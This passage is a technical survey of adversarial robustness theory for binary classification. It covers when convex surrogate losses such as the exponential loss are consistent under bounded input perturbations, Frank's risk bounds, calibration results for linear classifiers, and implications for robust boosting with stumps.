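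With ε = 0.15, the adversary can shift both classes towards zero until they overlap between −0.05 and 0.05. Half of the data then lie in the overlap, where each label has probability ½. The lowest robust error is ¼ and the lowest robust exponential loss is ½. Thresholds at −0.05 and 0.05 both have a robust error of ¼ and disagree only on the overlap. But a classifier that labels the left half of the overlap +1 and the right half −1 has a robust error of ½, so the two thresholds are not equivalent.

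The loss hardly penalises this bad labelling. Let F_n be −n to the left of the overlap, 1/n on its left half, −1/n on its right half and n to the right of it. The half of the data that can reach the overlap has a worst-case margin of −1/n, and the rest has a margin of n. The robust loss, ½·exp(1/n) + ½·exp(−n), therefore tends to its minimum of ½, while the robust error stays at twice its minimum. So convex losses can fail even when a useful robust classifier exists.

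Without an adversary, the condition always holds. Two classifiers with the lowest ordinary error can disagree only where η = ½ or where there are no data, and any labelling of those inputs gives the same error.

### The same condition, seen from the attack

For positive ε and data with a density, Frank also states the condition in terms of the attack. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves no probability on inputs where both labels are equally likely. Equivalently, η* = ½ has probability zero, where η* is the probability of label +1 at a given input after that attack.

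The link between the two versions is a function that extends η* to every input, including those the attacked data never reach. Frank explains in the paper's 2024 preprint that labelling an input +1 where this function is above ½ gives an adversarial Bayes classifier, as does labelling it +1 where the function is at least ½. These two classifiers disagree only where the function equals ½. The best output for the exponential loss is zero there, so outputs close to zero give nearly the minimum loss, whatever their sign.

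One of Frank's examples uses two bell curves of equal width. Let both classes be equally common and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with label −1 centred at −1 and label +1 at 1. Suppose ε is below 1 and the adversary moves every point by ε towards the other class. The centres are now at −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε, and the best output for the exponential loss on the moved data is

F(x) = (1 − ε)x.

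This function increases with x, so the worst shift always moves a point with label +1 left by ε and a point with label −1 right by ε. F and the attack are therefore best responses to each other, so both are optimal. After the attack, the labels are equally likely only at x = 0, which has probability zero, and the exponential loss is consistent.

At ε = 1 the two curves coincide after the attack, and η* is ½ everywhere. Frank's condition holds only when ε is less than half the distance between the centres, which here means ε < 1. The next table shows a stump that points the wrong way, with output 1/n below zero and −1/n at zero and above. Its robust loss tends to 1 as n grows.

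| ε | Lowest robust exponential loss | Excess loss of the wrong-way stump, in the limit | Lowest robust error | Robust error of the wrong-way stump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.309 | 0.933 |
| 0.8 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.421 | 0.964 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.480 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.977 |

Consistency fails only in the last row. But at ε = 0.95, a training algorithm has to get within about 0.001 of the lowest loss to rule out a stump that is wrong on 97% of the data.

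In Frank's other example, the two classes are bell curves with the same centre and different widths, and the condition holds for every ε. Far enough from the centre, almost all points belong to the wider class, even after any bounded shift. A classifier that predicts the narrower class inside a wide enough interval and the wider class outside it therefore has a robust error below ½.

The ordinary problem can have a unique best classifier even when the adversarial problem does not. Frank refers to a distribution where this happens at every positive ε. She hopes that a small enough ε would avoid this for sufficiently regular data, but nobody has proved a general theorem.

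There is a method for checking in one dimension, where every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose boundary points are more than 2ε apart. One can therefore set the derivative of the robust error to zero at each point separately. If the classifier switches from −1 to +1 at t, the density of label +1 at t + ε must equal the density of label −1 at t − ε. For the bell curves of equal width and ε below 1, this gives t = 0. The method fails in higher dimensions, where some distributions have no adversarial Bayes classifier with a smooth enough boundary, and finding a replacement is an open problem.

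### How quickly the error follows the loss

Consistency only concerns the limit as the excess loss goes to zero. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank asks how large the excess robust error can be when the excess loss is small but not zero.

Bartlett and colleagues answered this question in 2006 for the case without an adversary. For the exponential loss, an excess error of θ requires an excess loss of at least 1 − √(1 − θ²). An excess loss of z therefore limits the excess error to √(2z − z²), or roughly √(2z) when z is small. For example, an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to about 0.14, and making that bound ten times smaller requires an excess loss about a hundred times smaller.

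The slow rate comes from inputs where η is close to ½, because predicting the wrong class there costs little surrogate loss. Massart's noise condition excludes them. It requires a number a > 0 such that

|η − ½| ≥ a

at almost every input. With a = 0.3, for instance, the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.8.

Under this condition the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss. For the exponential loss, the lowest conditional risk, 2√(η(1 − η)), is largest at the values of η closest to ½. At η = ½ − a it is

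2√((½ − a)(½ + a)) = √(1 − 4a²).

An output with the wrong sign has a conditional risk of at least 1, so each misclassified input has an excess loss of at least 1 − √(1 − 4a²). Its excess error is at most 1. Averaging over all inputs gives

excess error ≤ excess loss / (1 − √(1 − 4a²)).

The constant is about 49.5 for a = 0.1, 5 for a = 0.3 and 1 for a = 0.5. For small a it grows like 1/(2a²).

This bound is somewhat loose, because the excess error at a misclassified input is |2η − 1|, which can be much less than 1. Using the exact value lowers the constant to (1 + √(1 − 4a²))/(2a), which is 9.9 for a = 0.1 and 3 for a = 0.3.

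### The bound under attack

Frank's linear bound for the robust error has the same form. In the June 2025 preprint it reads

excess robust error ≤ 2.618 · excess robust loss / (φ(0) − C*(½ − a)),

where 2.618 stands for (3 + √5)/2. For the exponential loss, the denominator is again 1 − √(1 − 4a²). The bound holds for every function F and doesn't need the data to have a density. Its main assumption is that |η* − ½| ≥ a for almost all of the data after some attack that is optimal for the surrogate loss. The condition applies to η* and not to η.

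The proof compares this optimal attack with the worst attack on F. If F misclassifies a point under the optimal attack, the ordinary bound is enough. The difficult points are those that F classifies correctly under the optimal attack but misclassifies under another shift. For the exponential loss with a = 0.3, the proof splits these points by whether the margin after the optimal attack is above or below 0.079.

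- Above 0.079, the loss after the optimal attack is at most 0.924, but the other shift raises it to at least 1. Each such failure therefore costs at least 0.076 in loss, which gives a constant of 1/0.076 ≈ 13.1.
- Below 0.079, F is too close to zero. Its conditional risk is at least 0.924, when 0.8 or less was possible, so it has an excess of at least 0.124. This gives a constant of 8.1, and adding the ordinary constant of 5 for errors on the attacked data again gives 13.1.

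Frank chose the cut-off to make the two cases equal, which gives the factor of 2.618. She notes that this factor may not be the best possible.

A simple example limits how much the constant can be improved. Suppose all the data lie at one input, where label +1 has probability ½ + a. Leaving the points where they are is an optimal attack, so η* = ½ + a. Let F be 1/n at this input and −1/n at another input within reach. An attack can make F wrong on either label, so its excess robust error is ½ + a, while its excess loss tends to 1 − √(1 − 4a²) as n grows. No valid constant can be smaller than the ratio of this excess error to the limiting excess loss.

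| a | Smallest constant without an adversary | Smallest possible constant with an adversary | Frank's constant with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | at least 29.7 | 129.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | at least 8.4 | 31.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | at least 4.0 | 13.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | at least 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | at least 1.0 | 2.6 |

At a = 0.1, the adversary makes the best constant at least three times as large, so no proof could avoid all of the increase. For the hinge loss, the denominator is 2a, so Frank's constant at a = 0.1 is 13.1, about a tenth of its value for the exponential loss.

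For losses that are adversarially consistent on all data, setting a = 0 gives a linear bound without assumptions about the distribution. The bound's constant is 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss, although Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved a bound with a constant of 1 for that loss.

### Why clean labels are not enough

Massart's condition on the data limits how noisy the labels are, which one could estimate by labelling similar inputs several times. The condition on the attacked data also depends on the distances between the classes, on ε and on how the adversary would pair up points. Checking it directly requires finding an optimal attack for the whole distribution.

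The earlier example on a line has no label noise, since every point below zero has label −1 and every point above zero has label +1. The data therefore satisfy Massart's condition with a = 0.5, the best possible value. But at ε = 0.15, an optimal attack makes both labels equally likely for half of the data, so the attacked data don't satisfy the condition for any a > 0.

Frank gives an example where the condition does carry over. Inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, one on each side of zero and at least ε away from it. Label +1 has probability ¼ on the left and ¾ on the right. The best output for the exponential loss is −0.549 on the left and 0.549 on the right, and no allowed shift carries a point across zero. The adversary therefore gains nothing by moving points, so η* = η and a = ¼. Frank's constant for the exponential loss is then 19.5.

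Except when the robust error is zero, Frank leaves open which properties of the original data guarantee that the condition holds after an attack. Overlapping classes with smooth densities will often violate it. For the bell curves with ε below 1, η* rises continuously from 0 to 1 and passes through ½, so no positive a satisfies the condition, even though the exponential loss is consistent.

### When some classifier has zero robust error

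Learning theory calls a problem realizable when some classifier makes no errors, which here means no robust errors. This is the case whenever points with opposite labels are always more than 2ε apart. The lowest robust loss is then also zero, and Frank's bound becomes

robust error ≤ robust loss / φ(0).

For the exponential loss, φ(0) = 1, so this is the same upper bound that holds for every data set. But here the right-hand side can go to zero, so a convex loss with φ(0) > 0 cannot fail.

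The result does not require a density, so it applies to the finite training sets used in boosting. If every round finds a weak learner whose robust weighted error is below ½ by at least a fixed amount, the product bound for PRAdaBoost implies that the robust exponential loss on the training set converges to zero. The training set must then be realizable, so the counterexamples for convex losses do not apply to it.

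Conversely, if training points with opposite labels are more than 2ε apart, some function has zero robust error on them, but a sum of stumps may be unable to represent it. A realizable training set can also come from a distribution that is not realizable, because a small sample may contain no close pairs with opposite labels.

A nearly realizable distribution still gives a partial guarantee. If the lowest robust error is r, then by the minimax theorem the lowest robust exponential loss is at most 2√(r(1 − r)). Because the robust error never exceeds the loss, any sequence that minimises the loss ends with a robust error no higher than this bound, whether or not the loss is consistent. The bound is 0.063 for r = 0.001 and 0.20 for r = 0.01, but at r = 0.1 it is 0.6, which is too high to be useful.

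### The general bound and its price

Frank's third bound covers convex losses whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, even if η* comes arbitrarily close to ½. It depends on how much of the attacked data lies near a coin flip. Let h(z) be the probability that η* is within z of ½, and let H be the smallest concave function that is never below h. For the exponential loss, an excess robust loss of z first gives

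s = √(2(z/6) − (z/6)²),

which is the ordinary bound applied to a sixth of the excess loss. The excess robust error is then at most

6 · (s + min(1, √(−2e · H(s) · ln(2H(s))))),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. As z goes to zero, so do s and H(s), and therefore the whole bound.

For the bell curves with ε = 0.5, H(s) is about 2.8s when s is small. The bound is still above 1 at an excess loss of 10⁻⁶, and falls to about 0.5 at 10⁻⁸ and 0.18 at 10⁻¹⁰. No one measures a training run's distance from the lowest possible loss that precisely, so the bound proves convergence but has no practical use in this example.

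The actual behaviour is better, though still worse than without an adversary. The best function here is F(x) = x/2. If we replace it between −0.1 and 0.1 with a function that alternates rapidly between tiny positive and negative values, the robust loss rises by only 0.00003, but the robust error rises from 0.309 to 0.345. If we instead treated the attacked data as an ordinary problem with no further perturbation, choosing the wrong sign throughout that interval would raise the error by only 0.002.

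Halving the width of the interval halves the excess robust error but divides the excess loss by eight. So on these data, no bound on the excess robust error can shrink faster than the cube root of the excess loss. Frank's bound shrinks roughly like the fourth root, which is close to the best possible rate here. Most of its looseness comes from its large constants.

Frank describes the factors of 6 as artefacts of the proof and leaves open whether any of her bounds are optimal. The bounds concern the loss over the whole distribution, which a learner has to estimate from a finite sample, and she also leaves open how they combine with the resulting sampling error. In ordinary classification, the convex losses that need the fewest examples for this estimate tend to have the slower square-root bounds, and nobody has studied this trade-off with an adversary.

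The failures all involve outputs very close to zero, so moving the decision threshold away from zero also helps. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves guarantees for convex losses when the learner can choose the threshold after training. In the bell-curve example, predicting +1 only where F exceeds the tiny alternating values moves the boundary to 0.1 and reduces the excess robust error from 0.036 to 0.001.

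For boosted stumps under ℓ∞ shifts, this correction takes little computation. The sorting method computes the lowest and highest output the adversary can reach from each training point. Sorting these values and passing over them once then finds the threshold with the fewest robust training errors, as in the search for a robust split.

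## Do restricted models or non-convex losses change the answer?

Frank and Niles-Weed's test for consistent losses applies when F can be any function. A booster can choose only among weighted votes of its weak learners, so the vote with the lowest robust loss may differ from the vote with the fewest robust errors, even if the loss is consistent over all functions. The first results for a restricted class concern linear classifiers.

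### Linear classifiers with weights of fixed length

Bao and colleagues study linear models F(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖₂ = 1, where inputs lie in the unit ball and the adversary can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. By the dual-norm formula, the robust 0-1 loss is the ordinary 0-1 loss with its jump at yF(x) = ε instead of zero, and the robust version of a decreasing loss φ is φ(yF(x) − ε). They also consider φ(yF(x) − β) for other values of β.

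Suppose an input x has η = ½. If F(x) is between −ε and ε, an adversary can move x across the decision boundary, so the output counts as an error for both labels. An output outside that range is an error for only one label. A calibrated loss must therefore have a higher conditional risk at every output from −ε to ε than the lowest conditional risk possible outside that range. But a convex loss has its lowest conditional risk at zero, which is the output for any w orthogonal to x, so no convex loss is calibrated for this class, however it is shifted.

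The positive result covers bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses that satisfy a mild condition on their shape. Such a loss is calibrated exactly when

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α above ε and up to 1.

One candidate is the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1 and is flat outside that range. The table gives the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) for several losses, with ε = 0.1.

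| Loss | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1.005 | 1.128 | 1.543 | No |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Ramp, β = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | No |
| Ramp, β = 1 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.875 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Sigmoid, β = 0.5 | 0.6225 | 0.6222 | 0.6155 | 0.5976 | Yes |

The sigmoid passes narrowly for every β above zero. Its average falls by 0.025 between the outputs 0 and 1, a tenth as much as the average for the ramp with β = 1. The ramp passes when β is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The robust version of the ramp has β = ε, so it fails for any ε below ½.

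The 2020 version of the paper classed the ramp loss as calibrated for any β between 0 and 2. It compared each output's conditional risk with the lowest attainable anywhere in the unit ball, but calibration requires comparing it with the lowest attainable at the same input. An input 0.3 from the origin can only have outputs between −0.3 and 0.3. With β = 0.5, these all have the same conditional risk, 0.75, so an output of zero is as good as any other. The old test compared 0.75 with 0.625, which is attainable only for an input at the edge of the ball. The corrected 2021 version also withdraws a claim that calibration always implies consistency and adds a positive result for convex losses.

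### A noise gap, and weights that can grow

The added result assumes a noise gap, |2η − 1| ≥ ξ at almost every input, which is Massart's condition with ξ = 2a. The hinge loss is then calibrated for every ξ above zero. If η is above ½, the conditional hinge risk falls linearly as the output grows, so it is lowest at the largest output w can produce, which is the length of x. The conditional logistic risk is lowest at ln(η/(1 − η)), which exceeds ε in absolute value at every input when ξ is above tanh(ε/2).

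Bao and colleagues don't treat the exponential loss, but the same derivation works. Its best output is ½ ln(η/(1 − η)). For η = (1 + ξ)/2 this is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of ξ, which exceeds ε exactly when

ξ > tanh(ε).

At ε = 0.1, the more likely label must have a probability above 0.55, compared with 0.525 for the logistic loss. The robust exponential loss has the same threshold, because when the weights have length 1, the adversary only multiplies the loss by the constant exp(ε).

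This threshold depends on the fixed length of w, which makes the size of the output equal to the distance from the boundary. A booster's coefficients can grow, so its output can be larger than that distance. For example, suppose an input x is 0.5 from the origin and has η = 0.75. An output of 0.549 then minimizes the ordinary exponential loss. A weight vector of length 10, almost at right angles to x, produces this output with the boundary only 0.055 away, so the point is vulnerable at ε = 0.1 even though the ordinary loss is at its minimum.

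The robust loss rules this out by multiplying the ordinary loss by exp(ε) for each unit of the weight vector's length. Its minimiser over weight vectors of every length lies along x and is nonzero only if |2η − 1| exceeds ε divided by the length of x. For the example input, |2η − 1| must be above 0.2, and for inputs barely more than ε from the origin it must be close to 1.

Boosted stumps need much less, because F can stay constant over the ball around an input if no threshold falls inside it. A constant output of ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) has a robust conditional risk of 2√(η(1 − η)), while every function that an adversary can make wrong on the more likely label has a risk of at least 1.

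| Class of functions | Gap that the robust exponential loss needs at an input x |
|---|---|
| Linear, weights of length 1 | ξ > tanh(ε) |
| Linear, weights of any length | ξ > ε/‖x‖ |
| Boosted stumps, any coefficients | ξ > 0 |

The impossibility result carries over to boosters. In *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021) prove that the robust version of a convex, non-increasing loss is never calibrated for a class that meets two conditions. The class must contain F = 0, and for at least one input it must contain one function that is positive on the whole perturbation ball around that input and another that is negative on it. Boosted stumps with free coefficients meet both conditions. The theorem is stated for ℓ2 perturbations, but the proof doesn't depend on the norm. The theorem also counts an output of zero as wrong for both labels.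 If zero instead counts as a prediction of −1, calibration still fails, as shown by a stump with outputs −1/n and 1/n and a threshold inside the ball, as n grows.

### Ramp, sigmoid and hinge losses in practice

Bao and colleagues illustrated their theory with two bell-shaped clusters in the plane, one for each label. They relabelled the positive points nearest the boundary as negative and fitted a linear classifier with each loss. With the shifted ramp loss, 1.2% of the points lay within 0.1 of the decision boundary, compared with 10.4% for the shifted hinge loss, although the hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors.

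They also tracked the excess robust error during gradient descent on these clusters and on a pair without relabelled points. The error went towards zero on both datasets with the ramp and sigmoid losses, but on neither with the logistic loss. The hinge loss came close to the optimum only on the clusters without relabelling, even though those clusters also have no noise gap.

These runs are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. For margins above β − 1, the ramp loss is exactly half the hinge loss with the same shift, and below that it is less than half. At the most robust classifier for the relabelled data, the paper estimates the ramp loss at 0.550, exactly half the hinge loss of 1.100. Any classifier with a lower hinge loss than this one therefore also has a lower ramp loss. If minimising the hinge loss leads away from the most robust classifier, fully minimising the ramp loss should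 too, so the difference between the runs probably comes from the optimisation.

The other experiments separate the MNIST digit 0 from each of the other digits, after reducing every image to two features. All losses have a shift of 0.5, and ε is 0.1. Each pair in the table gives the clean error and then the robust error, both as percentages averaged over 50 trials.

| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
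|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 vs 1 | 1.2 / 3.4 | 0.5 / 1.7 | 3.8 / 8.7 | 22.8 / 32.1 |
| 0 vs 2 | 5.0 / 11.1 | 5.9 / 13.3 | 5.8 / 10.9 | 20.6 / 28.1 |
| 0 vs 5 | 11.7 / 23.3 | 18.5 / 34.0 | 11.7 / 23.3 | 19.3 / 26.9 |
| 0 vs 7 | 2.7 / 6.7 | 2.7 / 7.3 | 4.5 / 9.0 | 21.4 / 30.2 |
| 0 vs 9 | 4.0 / 8.2 | 4.4 / 10.1 | 4.6 / 9.2 | 19.2 / 27.9 |

The ramp had a lower robust error than the hinge on six of the nine pairs, a higher one on two and the same on one. But a shift of 0.5 is outside the corrected range for the ramp, which is 0.9 to 1.1 at this ε. The sigmoid, the only calibrated loss in the table, did worse than the hinge on seven of the nine pairs.

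The ramp also had a lower clean error than the hinge on eight pairs, so its advantage isn't specific to attacks. On zeros and ones, the logistic loss had a clean error of 22.8%, compared with 0.5% for the sigmoid using the same two features, so something other than the adversary must have caused the logistic loss's high error.

### Why calibration is not enough in a restricted class

Calibration is checked separately at each input, as if the learner could pick a different function from the class each time. But training produces a single function for all inputs, and in a restricted class the function that is best at one input may be poor at another.

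For example, suppose every label is fixed and the class contains only f, g, −f and −g. Under attack, f is correct on 90% of the points, but with a worst-case margin of only 0.1. The function g is correct on 80%, with a worst-case margin of 1. Under the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, which is 1 up to a margin of zero and then falls to 0 at a margin of 1, the robust loss of f is

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.91,

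and that of g is 0.2. Minimising the loss selects g, which has twice as many robust errors as f. Yet the loss is calibrated for this class, because at any single point either g or −g has a loss of zero.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that the robust ρ-margin loss is calibrated for every symmetric class, meaning one that contains −F whenever it contains F. At an input with η = ½, a function that takes both signs in the ball has a conditional risk of 1. A function that keeps the same sign throughout the ball, with a worst-case margin m of at most ρ, has a lower risk of 1 − m/(2ρ). They derive consistency from calibration under two further assumptions about the data. The lowest robust error in the class is zero, and some member of the class reaches the lowest ordinary ρ-margin loss of all functions. The example with f and g violates the first assumption.

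A booster with free coefficients doesn't need either assumption, because it can scale its ensemble up. Multiplying f by ten raises its margins to 1 and lowers its loss from 0.91 to 0.1, which is its robust error. In general, as the coefficients of an ensemble grow in proportion, the ρ-margin loss of every point with a positive worst-case margin goes to zero and that of every other point stays at 1. The lowest robust ρ-margin loss in the class therefore equals the lowest robust error in the class. As with the class of all functions, this gives

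excess robust error ≤ excess robust ρ-margin loss,

with both excesses measured from the best weighted vote instead of the best function. This holds for any data and any set of weak learners, provided that an output of zero counts as an error.

The same inequality implies that such a loss is hard to minimise. On n training points, any ensemble whose loss is less than 1/n above the minimum has the fewest possible robust errors. When ε = 0, such an ensemble is a weighted vote with the fewest training errors, which is NP-hard to find. Convex losses avoid this difficulty only because their minimiser may make more errors than that vote.

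### Bounds that depend on the class

*H-consistency bounds* are inequalities of this kind for a class of functions H. They limit how far a function's error can be above the lowest error in H, given how far its surrogate loss is above the lowest surrogate loss in H. The dissertation *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* is about these bounds.

In general the bounds also contain *minimisability gaps*. The gap of a loss is its lowest average over the data for a single member of H, minus the average of the lowest values that members of H can reach at each input separately. In the example with f and g, the gap is 0.2 for the ρ-margin loss and 0.1 for the robust error, and the bound reads

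excess robust error + 0.1 ≤ excess robust loss + 0.2.

The excess loss of g is zero, but the bound still allows an excess error of 0.1, which is exactly what g has. So when the gap is large, even minimising the loss perfectly does little to guarantee a low error.

For the adversarial problem, the dissertation derives bounds for the ρ-margin loss. It also proves that, under mild assumptions that most hypothesis classes meet, no useful bound exists for the robust versions of convex losses or the unshifted sigmoid loss. A stump with outputs −1/n and 1/n demonstrates this for the exponential loss. At an input where both labels are equally likely, the stump's excess loss tends to zero as n grows, but its excess error stays at ½. A bound that holds for all data must therefore allow an excess error of ½, however small the excess loss.

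The flat parts of the ρ-margin loss make training by gradient descent difficult, so the dissertation introduces smooth adversarial losses for several classes, based on a family of losses that includes cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. In every experimental setting, with three runs each, networks trained with these losses had higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than networks trained with TRADES, a standard method that trades clean accuracy against stability under attack. The experiments used two strong attacks, a version of PGD and the AutoAttack suite, so they don't certify the networks' robustness. They also didn't test sums of trees.

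### Is the model class to blame?

Mansour and colleagues blame failures under label noise on the class of linear separators, not on convexity, and Long and Servedio's data show why. The data have one point at (1, 0), one at (0.05, 0.25) and two at (0.05, −0.05), all with the true label +1. Suppose noise flips 10% of the labels at each position, and F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly, but the exponential loss is lowest at weights of about (1.27, 2.01), which misclassify the two points at (0.05, −0.05).

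| Position | Output at the lowest exponential loss | Best output for that position alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| (0.05, −0.05), two points | −0.04 | 1.10 |

Half the points end up on the wrong side. Raising w₂ increases the output at (0.05, 0.25) five times as fast as it lowers the output at (0.05, −0.05), and the gain at the one point outweighs the harm at the other two. A tree can avoid this conflict by giving each position its own leaf with an output of 1.10. Mansour and colleagues' booster can similarly apply a new weak learner to only part of the input space, as a tree does when it splits one leaf. They also show that asymmetric losses, which treat the two labels differently, do not solve the problem for linear separators.

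Only half of this argument transfers to perturbed inputs in general, but all of it transfers on these four points. Label +1 has a probability of 0.9 at every position, so the adversary gains nothing by moving points, whatever ε is. A constant output of 1.10 therefore minimises the robust exponential loss over all functions and also has the lowest robust error. If a linear separator does worse, the cause is the restriction to linear separators.

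However, on data where the adversary can create ties between the labels, the convex loss fails even when the learner can use any function. A richer class doesn't help because the failing sequences consist of functions that change sign within the ball, and a tree with leaves narrower than ε can represent many of these functions.

### What boosting loses without convexity

Boosting depends on convexity more than most methods do, because it adds one learner at a time and never changes the earlier ones. The five points on a line show what can go wrong. Let ε = 0.05, and let a booster minimise the robust ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1. It uses stumps whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the limit Andriushchenko and Hein chose.

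The best first stump outputs 1 below 0.4 and −1 from there on. Four points then have a worst-case margin of 1 and a loss of 0, while the point at 0.9 has a margin of −1 and a loss of 1, so the average loss is 0.2. A second stump can raise the margin at 0.9 only to 0, where the loss is still 1, so no second stump lowers the average and the booster stops with a robust error of 0.2. But adding two stumps that each output 0 below 0.8 and 1 from there on would bring both the loss and the robust error to zero. With the robust exponential loss, the second stump already makes all five worst-case margins positive.

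Shrinkage is safe with a convex loss, but it also fails here. If outputs were unlimited, adding a single stump that outputs 2 above 0.8 would remove the last error, but adding half of that stump would change nothing.

The cause is the weight each loss gives a training point, which is the steepness of the loss at the point's current margin.

| Loss | Margin −5 | Margin −2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 2 |
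|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 148 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two consistent losses give little or no weight to the mistakes that AdaBoost concentrates on. That is sensible for points that no classifier could protect, but the losses treat points that the booster hasn't fixed yet in the same way. They also lack AdaBoost's guarantee that each round multiplies the loss by a factor of 2√(e(1 − e)), where e is the weighted error. After the first stump in the example, the ρ-margin loss has a slope of zero in every helpful direction, so a weighted error below ½ no longer implies progress.

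Although the sequence of updates is difficult, a single update remains manageable. For a fixed threshold and jump sign, the ρ-margin loss of the term-by-term bound is piecewise linear in the two outputs, so an algorithm can find the best pair by checking the corners of the pieces.

The robust boosters of Andriushchenko and Hein, Guo and colleagues, Abernethy and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all use the exponential loss or a form of cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues minimise the robust 0-1 loss directly when they fit individual trees, but not when they combine them. These experiments therefore don't show whether an adversarially consistent loss would produce a better ensemble.

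One compromise would be to find the weak learners with the exponential loss and then adjust only their coefficients with the ρ-margin loss. In the five-point example, AdaBoost's three stumps have a smallest worst-case margin of 0.437, so multiplying all the coefficients by 2.3 is enough to bring the ρ-margin loss to zero. On data where some errors are unavoidable, the adjustment would be a non-convex problem with one variable per learner, but it would start from a good ensemble, and the algorithm could reject any step that raises the loss.
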